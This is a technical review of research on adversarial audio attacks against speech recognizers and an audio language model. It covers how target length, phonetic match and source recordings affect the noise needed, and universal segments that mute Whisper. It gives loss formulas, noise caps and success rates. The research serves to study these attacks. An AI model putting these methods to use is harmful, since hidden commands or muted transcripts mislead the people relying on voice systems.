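In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2019), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues made 200 attacks for each phone rate, pairing various target texts with speech recordings of various lengths. Each attack ran for 500 steps, with a setting called λ that let the perturbation exceed the masking thresholds by about 20 dB. The word error rate, measured against the target, was lowest at about 4 phones per second, a third of the pace of reading aloud. Lower phone rates made little difference,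 and higher ones produced clearly more errors.

This experiment restricted the noise and measured errors, so a harder target led to more wrong words rather than a louder perturbation. The restriction and the short run also had large effects on the error rate. In a separate test with one target text, the word error rate after 500 steps was 36% with the same λ and 2% with no thresholds. Doubling the number of steps reduced the 36% to 22%. Some of the errors at high phone rates would probably have disappeared with more steps or more noise.

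Schönherr and colleagues then used only sparse targets. When they counted how many steps random pairs of recording and text needed, they picked a new recording whenever the phone rate exceeded 6. Their later success rates on those pairs therefore don't apply to text at a normal speaking pace.

Another of their tests suggests why density matters. Before optimizing, their attack searches for the timing of the target's phones that best suits the recording. When they spread the phones evenly over the recording instead, the word error rate rose from 36% to 64%, and their measure of audible noise rose from 5.5 to 7.0 dB. Well-chosen timing thus makes the attack more accurate and quieter, but a dense target leaves less choice of timing, and a target at DeepSpeech's full rate leaves none.

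In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) measured the loudness of the perturbations as well as errors. They attacked a version of Kaldi they had built to discard sounds people can't hear, which forces an attacker to make audible changes. They ran 20 attacks of up to 1,000 steps each at every phone rate from 1 to 20 phones per second, 400 in total. The segmental SNR fell as the phone rate rose, meaning that denser text needed louder perturbations. Above 12 phones per second, roughly the pace of reading aloud, the SNR stayed about level.

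That plateau may not mean that additional phones require no extra noise. The 2018 attack keeps lowering its cap on the noise, but in the DOMPTEUR attack the amount of noise depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves. On unmodified Kaldi, with no attempt to hide the noise, raising the learning rate from 0.05 to 1 lowered the average segmental SNR from 5.8 to −13.7 dB, although nearly every attack succeeded at both settings. If the attacks on dense targets mostly ran to the 1,000-step limit, they would have moved about equally far and ended up about equally loud, even if some targets could have been reached with less noise than others.

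The tested range also stops at twenty phones per second, or about 23 characters per second, which is less than half the rate Carlini and Wagner got from DeepSpeech.

### Three short commands

Miao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FAAG*, concluded instead that target length did not determine either the success or the distortion of an attack on DeepSpeech. FAAG is a faster variant of the 2018 attack, which alters the whole recording. FAAG alters only the start, using just enough audio to fit the target at the speaker's own pace. The researchers compared the two attacks on 100 clips from TIMIT, a collection of read sentences.

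| Target | Characters | Whole clip altered: distortion | Whole clip: characters correct | FAAG: share of clip altered | FAAG: distortion | FAAG: characters correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| call john | 9 | 27 dB | 84.4% | 29.5% | 33 dB | 85.1% |
| call john smith | 15 | 29 dB | 89.1% | 45.7% | 35 dB | 91.3% |
| call john smith and david | 25 | 32 dB | 95.5% | 70.2% | 35 dB | 95.5% |

All three targets are much shorter than an ordinary sentence, so length could have little effect. The attacks also stopped after 1,000 steps, a fifth of the 2018 limit, and many hadn't reached their targets. Miao and colleagues measure success as the share of correct characters, which makes the longer phrases look easier, even though the whole-clip attack left an average of between one and two wrong characters in each of the three phrases.

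The paper is inconsistent about whether a larger distortion figure means a louder or a quieter perturbation, which must be resolved before drawing a slope from the figures. Its formula subtracts the peak level of the original recording from that of the altered one. By that formula, 29 dB would mean that the altered recording peaks 28 times as high as the original, yet the two waveforms look almost the same in the paper's plots. The figures resemble the −31 dB from 2018 with the minus sign left off, in which case larger would mean quieter, but Miao and colleagues treat larger as louder.

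Another result in the paper suggests that its decibel figures give the level of the perturbation alone, 20 · log₁₀ (max |δ|). The paper lists 84.6 dB for Yakura and Sakuma's attack, which has to work when played through a loudspeaker. If this meant −84.6 dB relative to the source, the perturbation would peak at no more than two steps on the 16-bit scale, which is far too quiet to survive playback. As the level of the perturbation alone, 84.6 dB is a peak of about 17,000 on that scale, and 29 dB is a peak of 28.

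If a larger figure means louder noise, the whole-clip figures rise by 5 dB over 16 characters, or about 0.3 dB per character, which is three times the 2018 rule. If a larger figure means quieter noise, longer targets needed less noise, which would contradict nearly everything else known about these attacks. Either way, the slope can't be estimated precisely from three averages that are rounded to whole decibels and come from phrases that each contain the previous one.

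The comparison between the two methods is more informative, again supposing that a larger figure means louder distortion. In FAAG, the altered stretch grows in proportion to the target, so the number of characters per second stays about the same, and the distortion rose by only 2 dB from the shortest phrase to the longest. When the whole clip was altered, longer phrases were also denser, and the distortion rose by 5 dB. Confining the phrase to the start of the clip added 6 dB for the two shorter phrases and 3 dB for the longest, which needed most of the clip anyway. This fits the idea that density matters more than length, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of density, because FAAG also used a learning rate ten times as high and had to keep the target separate from the speech that followed.

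Miao and colleagues also made the altered stretch too short by about the time of one character. The distortion rose from 30.9 to 36.3 dB with "and" added after the target, and from 38.6 to 43.0 dB with two spaces added instead. Accuracy fell by a little over one percentage point in both cases.

Those increases of about 5 dB are surprisingly large. Cutting the altered stretch to less than half of the clip raised distortion by only 6 dB, so removing a few frames should add far less than 5 dB. The averages come from only ten recordings, and when Miao and colleagues varied the length of the stretch more widely on a single recording, they found no regular relation between length and distortion. It's plausible that less audio makes the attack harder, but the size of the effect here is probably due to chance in the sample.

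### Long targets on short clips

In their tests on Lingvo, Qin and colleagues gave each recording a target about as long as its own transcript, because they considered it "unrealistic and overly challenging" to turn a ten-word clip into twenty words. Their 100% success rate over 1,000 attacks therefore applies to text at roughly the pace of the original speech, not to long targets on short clips.

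*Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) tested somewhat longer targets, using the same attack on an English and a German recognizer. When the target's length was within 10% of the original's, every attack succeeded. When the target was 50% longer than the original, the attack found a working perturbation for 97.5% of the sentences in each language, apparently 39 out of 40. The attack's second stage, which hides the noise below the masking threshold, succeeded for 95% of the English sentences and 97.5% of the German ones.

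An attack can usually produce a transcript 1.5 times as long as the original, at least in a small test. But a success rate doesn't measure how much louder the perturbation had to be.

The most useful recent data on loudness come from Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*. They mainly studied whether an attack on DeepSpeech makes a speaker's voice harder to identify, but they also report the average SNR for each target. They took one recording from each of 109 speakers and tried to make DeepSpeech transcribe it as each of 16 texts, from "yes" to sentences of more than 100 characters. Using the same recordings for every target removes most of the influence of source length.

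The average SNR ranged from about 40 dB down to about 15 dB, with two sentences of 108 and 111 characters at the noisy end. If the 40 dB belongs to the shortest texts, SNR fell by nearly 0.25 dB per character. SNR and relative distortion are different measures, but a change in one should roughly match a change in the other if the source stays the same and the noise is spread over the clip in a similar way.

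This growth is steeper than the 2018 rule, possibly because of the texts used. The longest are tongue-twisting sentences full of rare letters and consonant clusters, such as "a plump knight's jovial frog", and Carlini and Wagner had found that some letters are harder to force than others. Dar and colleagues didn't include a long text made of easy words, so their results can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

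The number of speakers in the results also falls, from 109 for the shortest texts to 95, then 81, and finally 47 for one sentence of 123 characters. The paper gives no reason. If speakers are missing because their attacks failed, the averages for long texts leave out the hardest recordings and understate the noise. Some clips may also have been too short for the 123-character sentence, which has two doubled letters and so needs 125 frames, or 2.5 seconds. Length can't account for all the missing speakers, though, because all 109 remain for the 44-character "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" but only 95 for the 34-character "glib jocks quiz nymph to vex dwarf".

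Taken at face value, the results for the short commands and the 16 texts imply that distortion rises by 0.25 to 0.3 dB per character, while the step from ordinary sentences to full rate implies around 0.1 dB. The first few dozen characters may add more distortion per character than later ones. That would also fit the plateau in DOMPTEUR, but differences in texts, step limits and measures could produce the same pattern.

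### Recognizers that write token by token

Nobody seems to have published a curve of distortion against target length for Whisper or another current transcription model. The nearest results are success rates from attacks that are harder than altering one recording fed directly to the model.

*Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (2021) describes a single sound that an attacker places before any recording to make the model output a chosen text. The model was Listen, Attend and Spell, the design on which Lingvo is based. Success rates generally fell as targets got longer or contained less common words. A ten-word target adapted from *Hamlet* worked on 1.6% of recordings in one test set and 2.0% in another, and a 26-word sentence about Sisyphus never worked. These rates don't apply to attacks computed for a single clip, because a sound that has to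 work on any recording can't be tailored to a particular one.

In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2-Audio, a speech language model, with targets of 2 to 32 words. They kept the music clips at 25 seconds and held the limit on the perturbation fixed. An attack succeeded if the reply contained the target text. The perturbation also had to survive compression by Opus, a format common in voice calls and messages.

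With targets of up to 8 words, the attack worked on all three clips at 24 kilobits per second and above. It became less reliable at 15 to 20 words and collapsed at 32. A density limit like DeepSpeech's can't explain the collapse, because 32 words in 25 seconds is only 1.3 words per second, about half the pace of reading aloud.

In a model that writes token by token, the total length may matter in its own right, because the perturbation has to produce every target token correctly. The final loss was about five times as high for the 32-word targets, at 0.052 compared with 0.011. If this is an average per token and the target has 40 tokens, the total loss is about 2.1, which is enough for one token to have a probability of only 12% even if all the others are certain. One such token can make the rest of the text come out wrong. For a target of ten tokens with an average loss of 0.011, no token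 could have a probability below about 90%.

The point at which the attack starts to fail is very uncertain because each condition had only three clips. At the intermediate lengths, the attack failed first at the lowest bitrate, 16 kilobits per second, and Roh and colleagues suspect that compression caused more of those failures than word count did. Their perturbations are also far louder than those in the DeepSpeech tests. Against the same model with spoken banking requests, the SNR was about 5.8 dB, so the noise had roughly half the amplitude of the speech.

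## How the original recording makes a target easier or harder

Target length explains only a little of the variation in distortion on DeepSpeech. The recording explains some of the rest. If a clip already contains many of the target's sounds in roughly the right order, the attacker has less to change. In 2017, a poor match between recording and target could prevent an attack altogether, but since 2018 it has mostly made attacks louder or slower.

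### From sound-alikes to arbitrary sentences

In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) attacked a CTC recognizer modelled on DeepSpeech 2. When the target sounded very different from the speech, the attack changed the transcript, but not necessarily into anything like the target. When the two sounded similar, the transcript moved toward the target without quite reaching it. In one example, the speaker said "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" and the target was "a green thank saint frenzier". The attack produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". The result was worse in a longer example, where the speaker said "no thanks I am glad to give you such easy happiness". The target ended in "leave you soggy happiness", but the transcript ended in "o yve have misser".

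Houdini is the name of their loss function. They designed it so that gradient descent could work on the error rate itself, instead of on a stand-in such as the CTC loss:

loss = P(g(t) − g(ŷ) < γ) · error(ŷ, t)

Here g(t) is the model's score for the target, g(ŷ) is its score for the current transcript, and γ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The gradient of this loss contains the factor exp(−d²/2), where d is the gap between the two scores. The factor is close to 1 when the scores are close, but about 0.000004 when they differ by 5. A target that scores far below the current transcript therefore produces almost no gradient. This may be part of why distant targets failed, though Cisse and colleagues don't suggest it. It can't be the whole reason if they used only the sign of the gradient, since shrinking the factor doesn't change the sign.

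Carlini and Wagner used the CTC loss, which Houdini was meant to replace. Because the CTC loss is a logarithm, its gradient doesn't fade as Houdini's does when the target is unlikely. They also optimized all of the clip's audio samples directly, over thousands of steps. They didn't test these changes separately, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

One of their experiments shows why an attack needs many steps. They measured the CTC loss along the straight line from the original recording to the altered recording from a finished attack, then over the same distance in the direction given by the signs of the gradient at the original recording. Moving in the second direction lowered the loss faster at first, but the loss soon levelled off, before the transcript matched the target. The gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to a distant target, so the attacker has to keep recomputing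 it. Cisse and colleagues also worked step by step, but they don't say how many steps they took.

With these changes, Carlini and Wagner reached every one of 1,000 randomly chosen targets, most of which presumably sounded nothing like the recording.

### What a longer source offers

Carlini and Wagner noticed that a given target is easier to produce from a longer recording, and they offer a partial explanation. It is easy to make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing, as the next section describes. In a long recording, the attack can therefore make the model ignore the sounds it doesn't need and keep a sequence that nearly matches the target. A short recording has fewer sounds to keep, so the attack has to create new ones.

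The clip from their 2018 talk, "most of them were staring quietly at the big table", could, for example, supply eight of the thirteen characters in "open the door", in the right order: the "o" of "most", the "e" of "them", the "n" of "staring", and "the" with the spaces around it. The attack would have to create the "p" and "door". A clip containing only "the big table" could supply four of the thirteen. Letters are only a rough guide to sounds, but a longer sentence will usually contain more of the sounds in a target.

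Carlini and Wagner didn't test this interpretation. Two other effects could make long recordings look easier to attack. A longer clip has more frames, so the optimizer can choose among more timings for the same text, whatever the clip contains. A longer clip is also more likely to include one very loud moment, which lowers the relative distortion even if the perturbation stays the same.

A good test would keep the target, the clip's duration and its peak level fixed, and change only the words. One speaker could record three sentences: one with the target's sounds in the right order, one with the same sounds in a different order, and one with few of them. If the explanation is right, the first sentence should need the least noise. Extending a clip with more speech in one version and with silence in another would show whether the extra sounds help or just the added time does. Researchers could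 also count how often a target letter in a finished attack falls on a frame where DeepSpeech already gave that letter, and compare the count with chance. Nobody seems to have published any of these tests.

*Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* suggests that an attack is likely to fail when the target has many letters and sounds that the original lacks. This might explain two failed attacks in the paper, including an English one that couldn't turn "Poor Alice" into "Alexa open the door and shut down alarm".

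This target is also nearly four times as long as the original, although the experiment was supposed to use targets 50% longer. It needs 40 DeepSpeech frames, or 0.8 seconds, while the original, "Poor Alice", takes about 0.7 seconds at an average reading pace. Unless the clip included some silence, the target may not have fitted in it. The German target that failed was nearly three times as long as its original. Length explains these two failures at least as well as missing sounds do.

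### Producing speech from music

The mismatch is greatest when the source contains no speech. Carlini and Wagner took five-second clips of classical music and used sentences from Common Voice as targets. They ran 20,000 steps of gradient descent, four times their limit for speech, and the mean distortion was −20 dB.

The paper calls this distortion "slightly larger" than for speech. Relative to the source, though, the perturbation's peak is about 3.5 times as high as the −31 dB mean for the ordinary CTC attack, and about eight times as high as the −38 dB from the per-frame loss. Both comparisons are rough because the paper doesn't report the loss used for the music, the number of clips or how much the results varied.

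An attack can start from silence. *CommanderSong* (2018), which hid spoken commands in songs to attack Kaldi, also worked with a silent clip as the source. The decibel measures are undefined in that case, because a silent clip has a peak of zero and no energy to compare the perturbation with.

An attack that has no source sounds to reuse may produce something speech-like. In *Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models*, the attacker places a single sound before any recording, so the sound can't draw on speech underneath it. The computed sounds were phonetically similar to their target texts.

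If sounds in the source help, a song with singing should be a better source than an instrumental piece. Yakura and Sakuma's *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* compares four seconds of a Bach cello suite with four seconds of an Owl City pop song that includes singing. The attacks had to survive playback through a loudspeaker and over the radio, so the perturbations were far louder than Carlini and Wagner's. The table gives the highest SNR at which DeepSpeech transcribed the audio as the target every time in both settings.

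| Target | Bach, no singing | Owl City, with singing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| hello world | 9.3 dB | 11.8 dB | 2.5 dB |
| open the door | 5.3 dB | 13.4 dB | 8.1 dB |
| ok google | 0.2 dB | 2.6 dB | 2.4 dB |

The pop song needed less noise than the Bach cello piece for all three phrases. (One sentence in the paper gives Bach the higher SNR, but this contradicts the paper's figures and explanation.) Yakura and Sakuma suggest that some of the sung sounds combine with the perturbation to form the target. The song's advantage varied a lot between phrases, as one would expect if it depends on which sounds the singer makes. But these are only two clips, and a pop song differs from a solo cello in many ways besides the voice.

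### Speech and music on Kaldi

Schönherr and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about music. They recommend music or birdsong as the source because an attack on a speech recording also has to obscure the original words, which typically takes a larger perturbation.

The attacks on Kaldi used about 70 speech clips and about 70 music clips, all with the same target text. The masking threshold is the level below which louder sounds at nearby frequencies hide the added noise. The allowance in the table is how far the noise was allowed to exceed this threshold. The "excess" is how far it did exceed the threshold on average over all times and frequencies, counting zero wherever it stayed below.

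| Allowance | Word error, 500 steps: speech | Music | Word error, 1,000 steps: speech | Music | Excess, 500 steps: speech | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no limit | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 10.11 dB | 4.92 dB |
| 50 dB | 7.0% | 8.2% | 3.9% | 10.1% | 6.67 dB | 3.92 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 13.9% | 5.0% | 9.6% | 6.53 dB | 3.56 dB |
| 30 dB | 16.4% | 22.7% | 7.5% | 15.1% | 5.88 dB | 3.53 dB |
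| 20 dB | 36.4% | 31.8% | 22.3% | 31.6% | 5.49 dB | 3.39 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.7% | 60.1% | 77.0% | 56.4% | 4.70 dB | 2.98 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 77.1% | 128.9% | 77.6% | 3.05 dB | 2.02 dB |

Music had a lower excess than speech at every setting. At an allowance of 20 dB, for example, the excess averaged 3.39 dB for music and 5.49 dB for speech. The word error rates are less clear. Speech gave fewer errors than music at allowances of 30 to 50 dB, and also at 20 dB when the attack ran for 1,000 steps. At 20 dB, doubling the number of steps cut the word error rate for speech from 36.4% to 22.3% but barely changed it for music.

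The attack worked better on music than on speech at the two tightest noise limits. At those limits, it often couldn't remove the original words from speech, and each leftover word counts as an error, so the error rate could exceed 100%. A music clip has no original words to remove. Speech can supply useful sounds, but the attack also has to remove the rest, which is harder under a tight noise limit.

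Much of the disagreement with Carlini and Wagner probably comes from how the two studies measured noise. Music tends to fill many frequencies continuously, while speech has pauses in which even faint noise is exposed. The same noise can therefore exceed the masking threshold by less in music than in speech. Peak distortion doesn't measure this difference, so music can hide noise better even if the attack has to add more of it.

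Eisenhofer and colleagues found a similar problem with segmental SNR. Their attacks on Kaldi generally scored better with music than with speech or birdsong, even though the altered clips sounded similarly distorted to them. They attribute the better scores to music's wider range of loudness.

Kaldi also recognizes phones and then searches for likely words, while DeepSpeech has to produce the right letters. Carlini and Wagner kept lowering their noise limit after each success, whereas Schönherr and colleagues fixed both the limit and the number of steps. It's hard to say how much each difference contributes to the gap without testing the same clips on both systems with both measures.

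Results may also differ between kinds of music, such as a solo instrument and a full band. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023), which looks for attacks that also work on models they weren't computed for, reports that simple music is easier to perturb than music with many elements.

### Where in the recording the target goes

The timing of the target also affects how well it fits the recording. Before optimizing, Schönherr and colleagues use forced alignment, a standard procedure that finds the most likely time in a recording for each sound of a text. The text is normally what the speaker said, but here it is the attacker's target, so the procedure finds where the recording already comes closest to the target's sounds. When it finds no alignment, the attack spreads the target evenly over the clip.

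The timing of the target affected accuracy much more when the noise was limited. At an allowance of 20 dB, switching from even spacing to forced alignment cut the word error rate from 64.29% to 36.43% and the excess from 7.04 to 5.49 dB. With no limit on the noise, the attack produced the target with few errors using either method. The word error rate was 1.43% with even spacing and 2.14% with forced alignment, and the excess fell from 11.62 to 10.11 dB.

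This is some of the best evidence that attacks reuse sounds in the source, since only the timing changed while the recordings and the target stayed the same. It isn't conclusive, because some of the improvement could come from a more natural rhythm. Forced alignment lets some sounds last longer than others, as in real speech, while even spacing gives them all the same time. A forced alignment taken from a different recording could test this, since it would keep a natural rhythm but remove the match with the source.

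Carlini and Wagner didn't need this extra stage for their ordinary attack, because the CTC loss lets the optimizer find a good alignment as it runs.

Miao and colleagues tested placement more directly with FAAG, their attack that alters only part of a clip. They tried to put "call john smith" at the start, middle and end of one recording, and measured success as the share of correct characters. At the start, FAAG matched or beat an attack on the whole clip. At the end, success stayed below 25%, and the word "call" was usually missing. In the middle, the attack failed however much audio they altered. They suspect the cause is DeepSpeech's language model, which uses the preceding words to predict what comes next.

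The way FAAG works suggests another reason. It cuts out a segment, computes the perturbation for that segment alone, and then rejoins the pieces. DeepSpeech's recurrent network carries information forward from earlier frames. A segment at the start of the clip has no earlier frames, which matches the conditions during optimization. If the segment comes later, the network has already processed other speech, which the optimization didn't account for.

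Miao and colleagues also found that when they put an unaltered recording in front of a finished attack, the target phrase disappeared from the transcript. This happened with both FAAG and the attack on the whole clip. A perturbation computed for one context can therefore stop working in another, even if its own samples are unchanged.

The placement test therefore doesn't show that the middle or end of a recording is inherently harder to attack. Carlini and Wagner replaced entire transcripts with whole sentences, and every character matched the target, including those in the middle and at the end. They optimized the perturbation over the whole recording at once, adjusting each part to fit the rest.

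### Comparing targets of equal length

To isolate the effect of phonetic mismatch, a study would have to compare targets of the same length that differ in how closely they resemble the recording. No published study appears to have done this and reported the noise, but three come close.

Miao and colleagues tried three 15-character commands on 100 recordings. With the whole clip altered, the average distortion was 29 dB for "call john smith", 27 dB for a command to call David, and 26 dB for "play music list". They conclude that the choice of words makes little difference. But some recordings presumably suit a given phrase better than others, and averaging over all 100 hides those differences. The noise also varied irregularly with the length of the altered stretch. They suggest this is because a larger "phoneme gap" between the target and the original words requires louder noise, but they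 didn't measure the gap.

In 2025, Dar and colleagues compared types of target, mainly by how much the attack changed the speaker's voice. They used speaker-recognition models to score how similar two voices are, and checked how well the scores still separated the true speaker from other people. Their measure, d′, is the difference between the average scores for the same speaker and for different speakers, divided by the spread of the scores. A lower d′ means the attack made the speaker harder to identify.

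With one of Dar and colleagues' models, d′ was 9.68 for "yes" and 3.07 for a 108-character sentence. Length doesn't explain all of the variation. The 34-character "Glib jocks quiz nymph to vex dwarf" gave 4.75, about the same as the 4.80 for the 44-character sentence about the quick brown fox. They conclude that hissing sounds such as "s" and "sh", and sounds such as "ch" and "j", make the voice less stable, while phrases rich in vowels keep it more stable.

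Their figures only partly support this. "Shhh she sees the sea fish" is full of hissing sounds, yet it scored 7.46, while the slightly shorter "call emergency services" scored 5.59. Speaker identity is also an indirect measure of difficulty, since a perturbation can change a voice without being especially loud. The results describe the targets, not how well each target matched a particular recording.

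*Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* came closest to the right experiment, because its targets ranged from a tiny edit of the original to a complete replacement, with little change in length. The target was either a completely different sentence of about the same length or the original with one word of negation inserted. Both kinds of target worked every time in 40 attempts per language. A smaller test changed a single speech sound, for example from "can" to "con".

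The researchers measured how loud the noise was in each attack, but they published only statistical comparisons between English and German, not the average loudness for each condition. The noise was significantly quieter in German when the attack changed the whole sentence, but not when it inserted a negation. They suggest that German's more regular spelling could matter. However, their German model had less training data and nearly twice the word error rate of the English model, so the language itself may not be the cause.

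Even a tiny change to the transcript may need more noise than expected, because minimizing the CTC loss keeps changing parts of the recording that already match the target. The per-frame loss from 2018 avoids most of this.

Researchers have largely not measured how the original recording affects attacks on current models. According to *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), recent studies of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 typically build standard gradient-based objectives into larger attacks. None of these studies seems to have reported how the words in the original recording affect the noise needed for a fixed target.

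## Forcing silence and deleting words

Making a recognizer write nothing takes less noise than making it write a chosen sentence. On DeepSpeech, Carlini and Wagner could silence any phrase with distortion below −45 dB, while chosen sentences required −31 or −38 dB on average, depending on the loss function. An attacker can also silence a model that writes token by token by forcing a single end-of-text token at the start. Some attackers may instead want to cut a transcript short, or to remove one word and keep the rest. Removing one word is an ordinary targeted attack, since the recognizer still has to write all the other words correctly.

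### Silence in a CTC model

To write nothing, DeepSpeech only has to avoid letters in every frame, which is a looser requirement than producing the right letters in the right order. The simplest version of the attack targets the empty text, which has just one alignment, with a blank in every frame. This works, but Carlini and Wagner did slightly better by also accepting spaces, since a transcript made only of spaces is effectively empty.

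In a three-second clip of 150 frames, accepting spaces raises the number of suitable sequences from one to 2<sup>150</sup>, or about 10<sup>45</sup>. An ordinary sentence can also have a vast number of alignments, but its letters must come in order, so the symbol in one frame restricts the symbols in others. For silence, every frame can be a blank or a space regardless of the rest, and the attacker has no alignment to hit. The loss is

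loss = Σᵢ max(0, letterᵢ − silentᵢ)

Here letterᵢ is the model's highest probability for any letter in frame i, and silentᵢ is its probability for the blank or the space, whichever is higher. A frame adds to the loss only while a letter is ahead, so the loss reaches zero once a blank or space leads everywhere. (The signs in the printed formula are reversed, as in the full-rate loss.)

Much of a recording probably meets this condition before the attack begins. At the LibriSpeech reading pace, DeepSpeech outputs about 12 letters per second, not counting spaces, across 50 frames. If each letter takes up one or two frames, at least half of the frames are already silent.

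At −45 dB, the perturbation's peak is less than half that of the −38 dB attacks and a fifth that of the −31 dB attacks. The real gap may be wider, because the paper gives −45 dB as enough for any phrase, while the other two figures are means. As with the full-rate attack, the paper doesn't report the number of clips or the decoder.

The choice of decoder could matter a great deal. Suppose that in each of three frames the blank has a probability of 0.51 and the letter "a" has 0.49. Greedy decoding outputs empty text, and the loss above is zero. But the empty text has a total probability of 13%, while the alignments that reduce to "a" add up to 74%, so beam search would output "a". As with sentences, an attacker facing beam search would need larger probability margins and presumably more noise.

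### One token that ends the transcript

An attacker can empty a Whisper transcript, however long the recording is, by making the model output the end-of-text token first. Forcing a twelve-token sentence requires thirteen correct tokens, including the end-of-text token. The attacker doesn't have to alter the speech to empty the transcript, because a short sound placed before it can be enough.

*Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* tried to silence three models with the same kind of audio network: a transducer, a CTC model, and Listen, Attend and Spell (LAS), which writes token by token. For each model, the researchers computed a single four-second sound meant to make it return an empty transcript for any recording. The results are given as ranges across two test sets.

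| Model | Silenced, sound placed before the speech | Silenced, sound added to the first four seconds |
|---|---|---|
| LAS | 99.4–99.5% | 99.4–99.7% |
| Transducer | 41.2–47.4% | 14.7–19.0% |
| CTC | 1.0–1.3% | 3.3–4.8% |

The LAS decoder selects which part of the audio to attend to as it produces the transcript. Under attack, its attention stayed on the computed sound, and it ended the transcript without using the rest of the recording. The CTC model has to give an output for every frame, and the frames after the sound still contain clear speech. The −45 dB result on DeepSpeech is consistent with this because that attack computed a new perturbation for each clip and spread it over the entire recording.

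The transducer's results are harder to explain. When the sound overlapped the speech, success fell sharply for recordings longer than four seconds, as one would expect, but when the sound came first, success was about the same at every length. The researchers suspect that a sound played before the speech puts the decoder into a state it can't recover from.

Silencing LAS also took less noise than making it output text. The sound placed before the speech had a relative distortion of about −31 dB for silence and −24 dB for "hello", with success above 99% for both. However, the attack allowed peaks up to full volume and did not penalize loudness, so these figures show where the optimizer stopped, which may be well above the least noise that would work.

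### A universal mute for Whisper

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, computed a 0.64-second segment that silences Whisper when placed before almost any English speech. They looked for the segment a that maximizes

Πⱼ P(first token is end-of-text | a followed by xⱼ), subject to max |a| ≤ 0.02

where the xⱼ are training recordings. They used about five hours of LibriSpeech recordings to compute one segment for each model, and then tested it on recordings it had not been fitted to. The table gives the percentage of recordings for which Whisper wrote nothing. Names ending in ".en" are English-only versions.

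| Whisper model | LibriSpeech (audiobooks) | TED talks | BBC television | Artie (short read sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny.en | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| tiny | 99.6 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| base.en | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| base | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| small.en | 98.6 | 93.1 | 98.3 | 92.4 |
| small | 98.7 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 97.0 |
| medium.en | 99.5 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
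| medium | 97.8 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 96.9 |

A random segment of the same length had no effect, so the result isn't just a reaction to noise at the start. Model size made little difference here, but when the segment had to be shorter or quieter, success fell faster for larger models than for smaller ones, and faster for multilingual versions than for English-only ones.

The cap of 0.02 is on a scale where full volume is 1, so it equals about 655 on the 16-bit scale. For a source that peaks at 10,000, that is −24 dB, or about 12 times the peak of a perturbation at −45 dB. But the two attacks add noise in very different ways. The Whisper segment lasts less than a second and leaves the speech unchanged, but no speech masks it. Its energy is spread fairly evenly over all frequencies, so Raina and colleagues expect it to sound like static.

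The attack's few failures were mostly on long recordings. Without the attack, the medium model transcribed an average of 43 words from the recordings that the attack failed to silence, compared with 17 from the rest. The attack still cut the 43-word average to 25, almost entirely by deleting words. For the tiny model, the average among failed recordings fell from 75 words to 11, though its 0.4% failure rate amounts to only about a dozen recordings.

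Raina and colleagues computed the segments only for transcribing English, but they also tried them while Whisper was translating speech in other languages into English.

| Whisper model | French | German | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| base | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| small | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| medium | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

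The paper concludes that the attack transfers less well to languages further from English. The base model's results fit this, but the small model was silenced most often on Korean and the medium model least often on French. The experiment also changed the language and the task together, so it can't show which change weakened the attack.

### Quieter segments and partial suppression

Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested how much quieter and shorter the segment could be. They used the tiny.en and small.en models and recordings of TED talks. With the original goal of complete silence, they lowered the cap from 0.02 to 0.005, a reduction of 12 dB, and still silenced 100% of recordings on tiny.en and 98% on small.en. At 0.0025, success fell to 74% on tiny.en and 9% on small.en.

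They then relaxed the goal by raising the end-of-text token's average probability over the first several tokens instead of requiring it to come first, so a few words could appear before the transcript stopped. They call this partial suppression and conclude that it allows a cap of 0.00125 and a 0.3-second segment. Their detailed results for tiny.en support the shorter segment better than the quieter one. "Length" here means the transcript's average length as a share of its length with a random segment.

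| Segment | Cap | Complete goal: empty | Complete goal: length | Partial goal: empty | Partial goal: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0.005 | 100% | 0% | 96% | 3% |
| 0.64 s | 0.0025 | 74% | 26% | 43% | 58% |
| 0.64 s | 0.00125 | 4% | 88% | 9% | 90% |
| 0.4 s | 0.005 | 80% | 18% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.3 s | 0.005 | 38% | 66% | 88% | 9% |
| 0.2 s | 0.005 | 22% | 82% | 6% | 88% |

At a cap of 0.0025, the partial goal suppressed less text than the complete goal, and at 0.00125 neither suppressed much. The case for the quieter segment depends on the word error rate, which the paper reports as 97% at 0.00125. That figure is hard to reconcile with the transcripts, which kept 90% of their length and had a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with the correct text) of 0.56, compared with 0.65 for a random segment.

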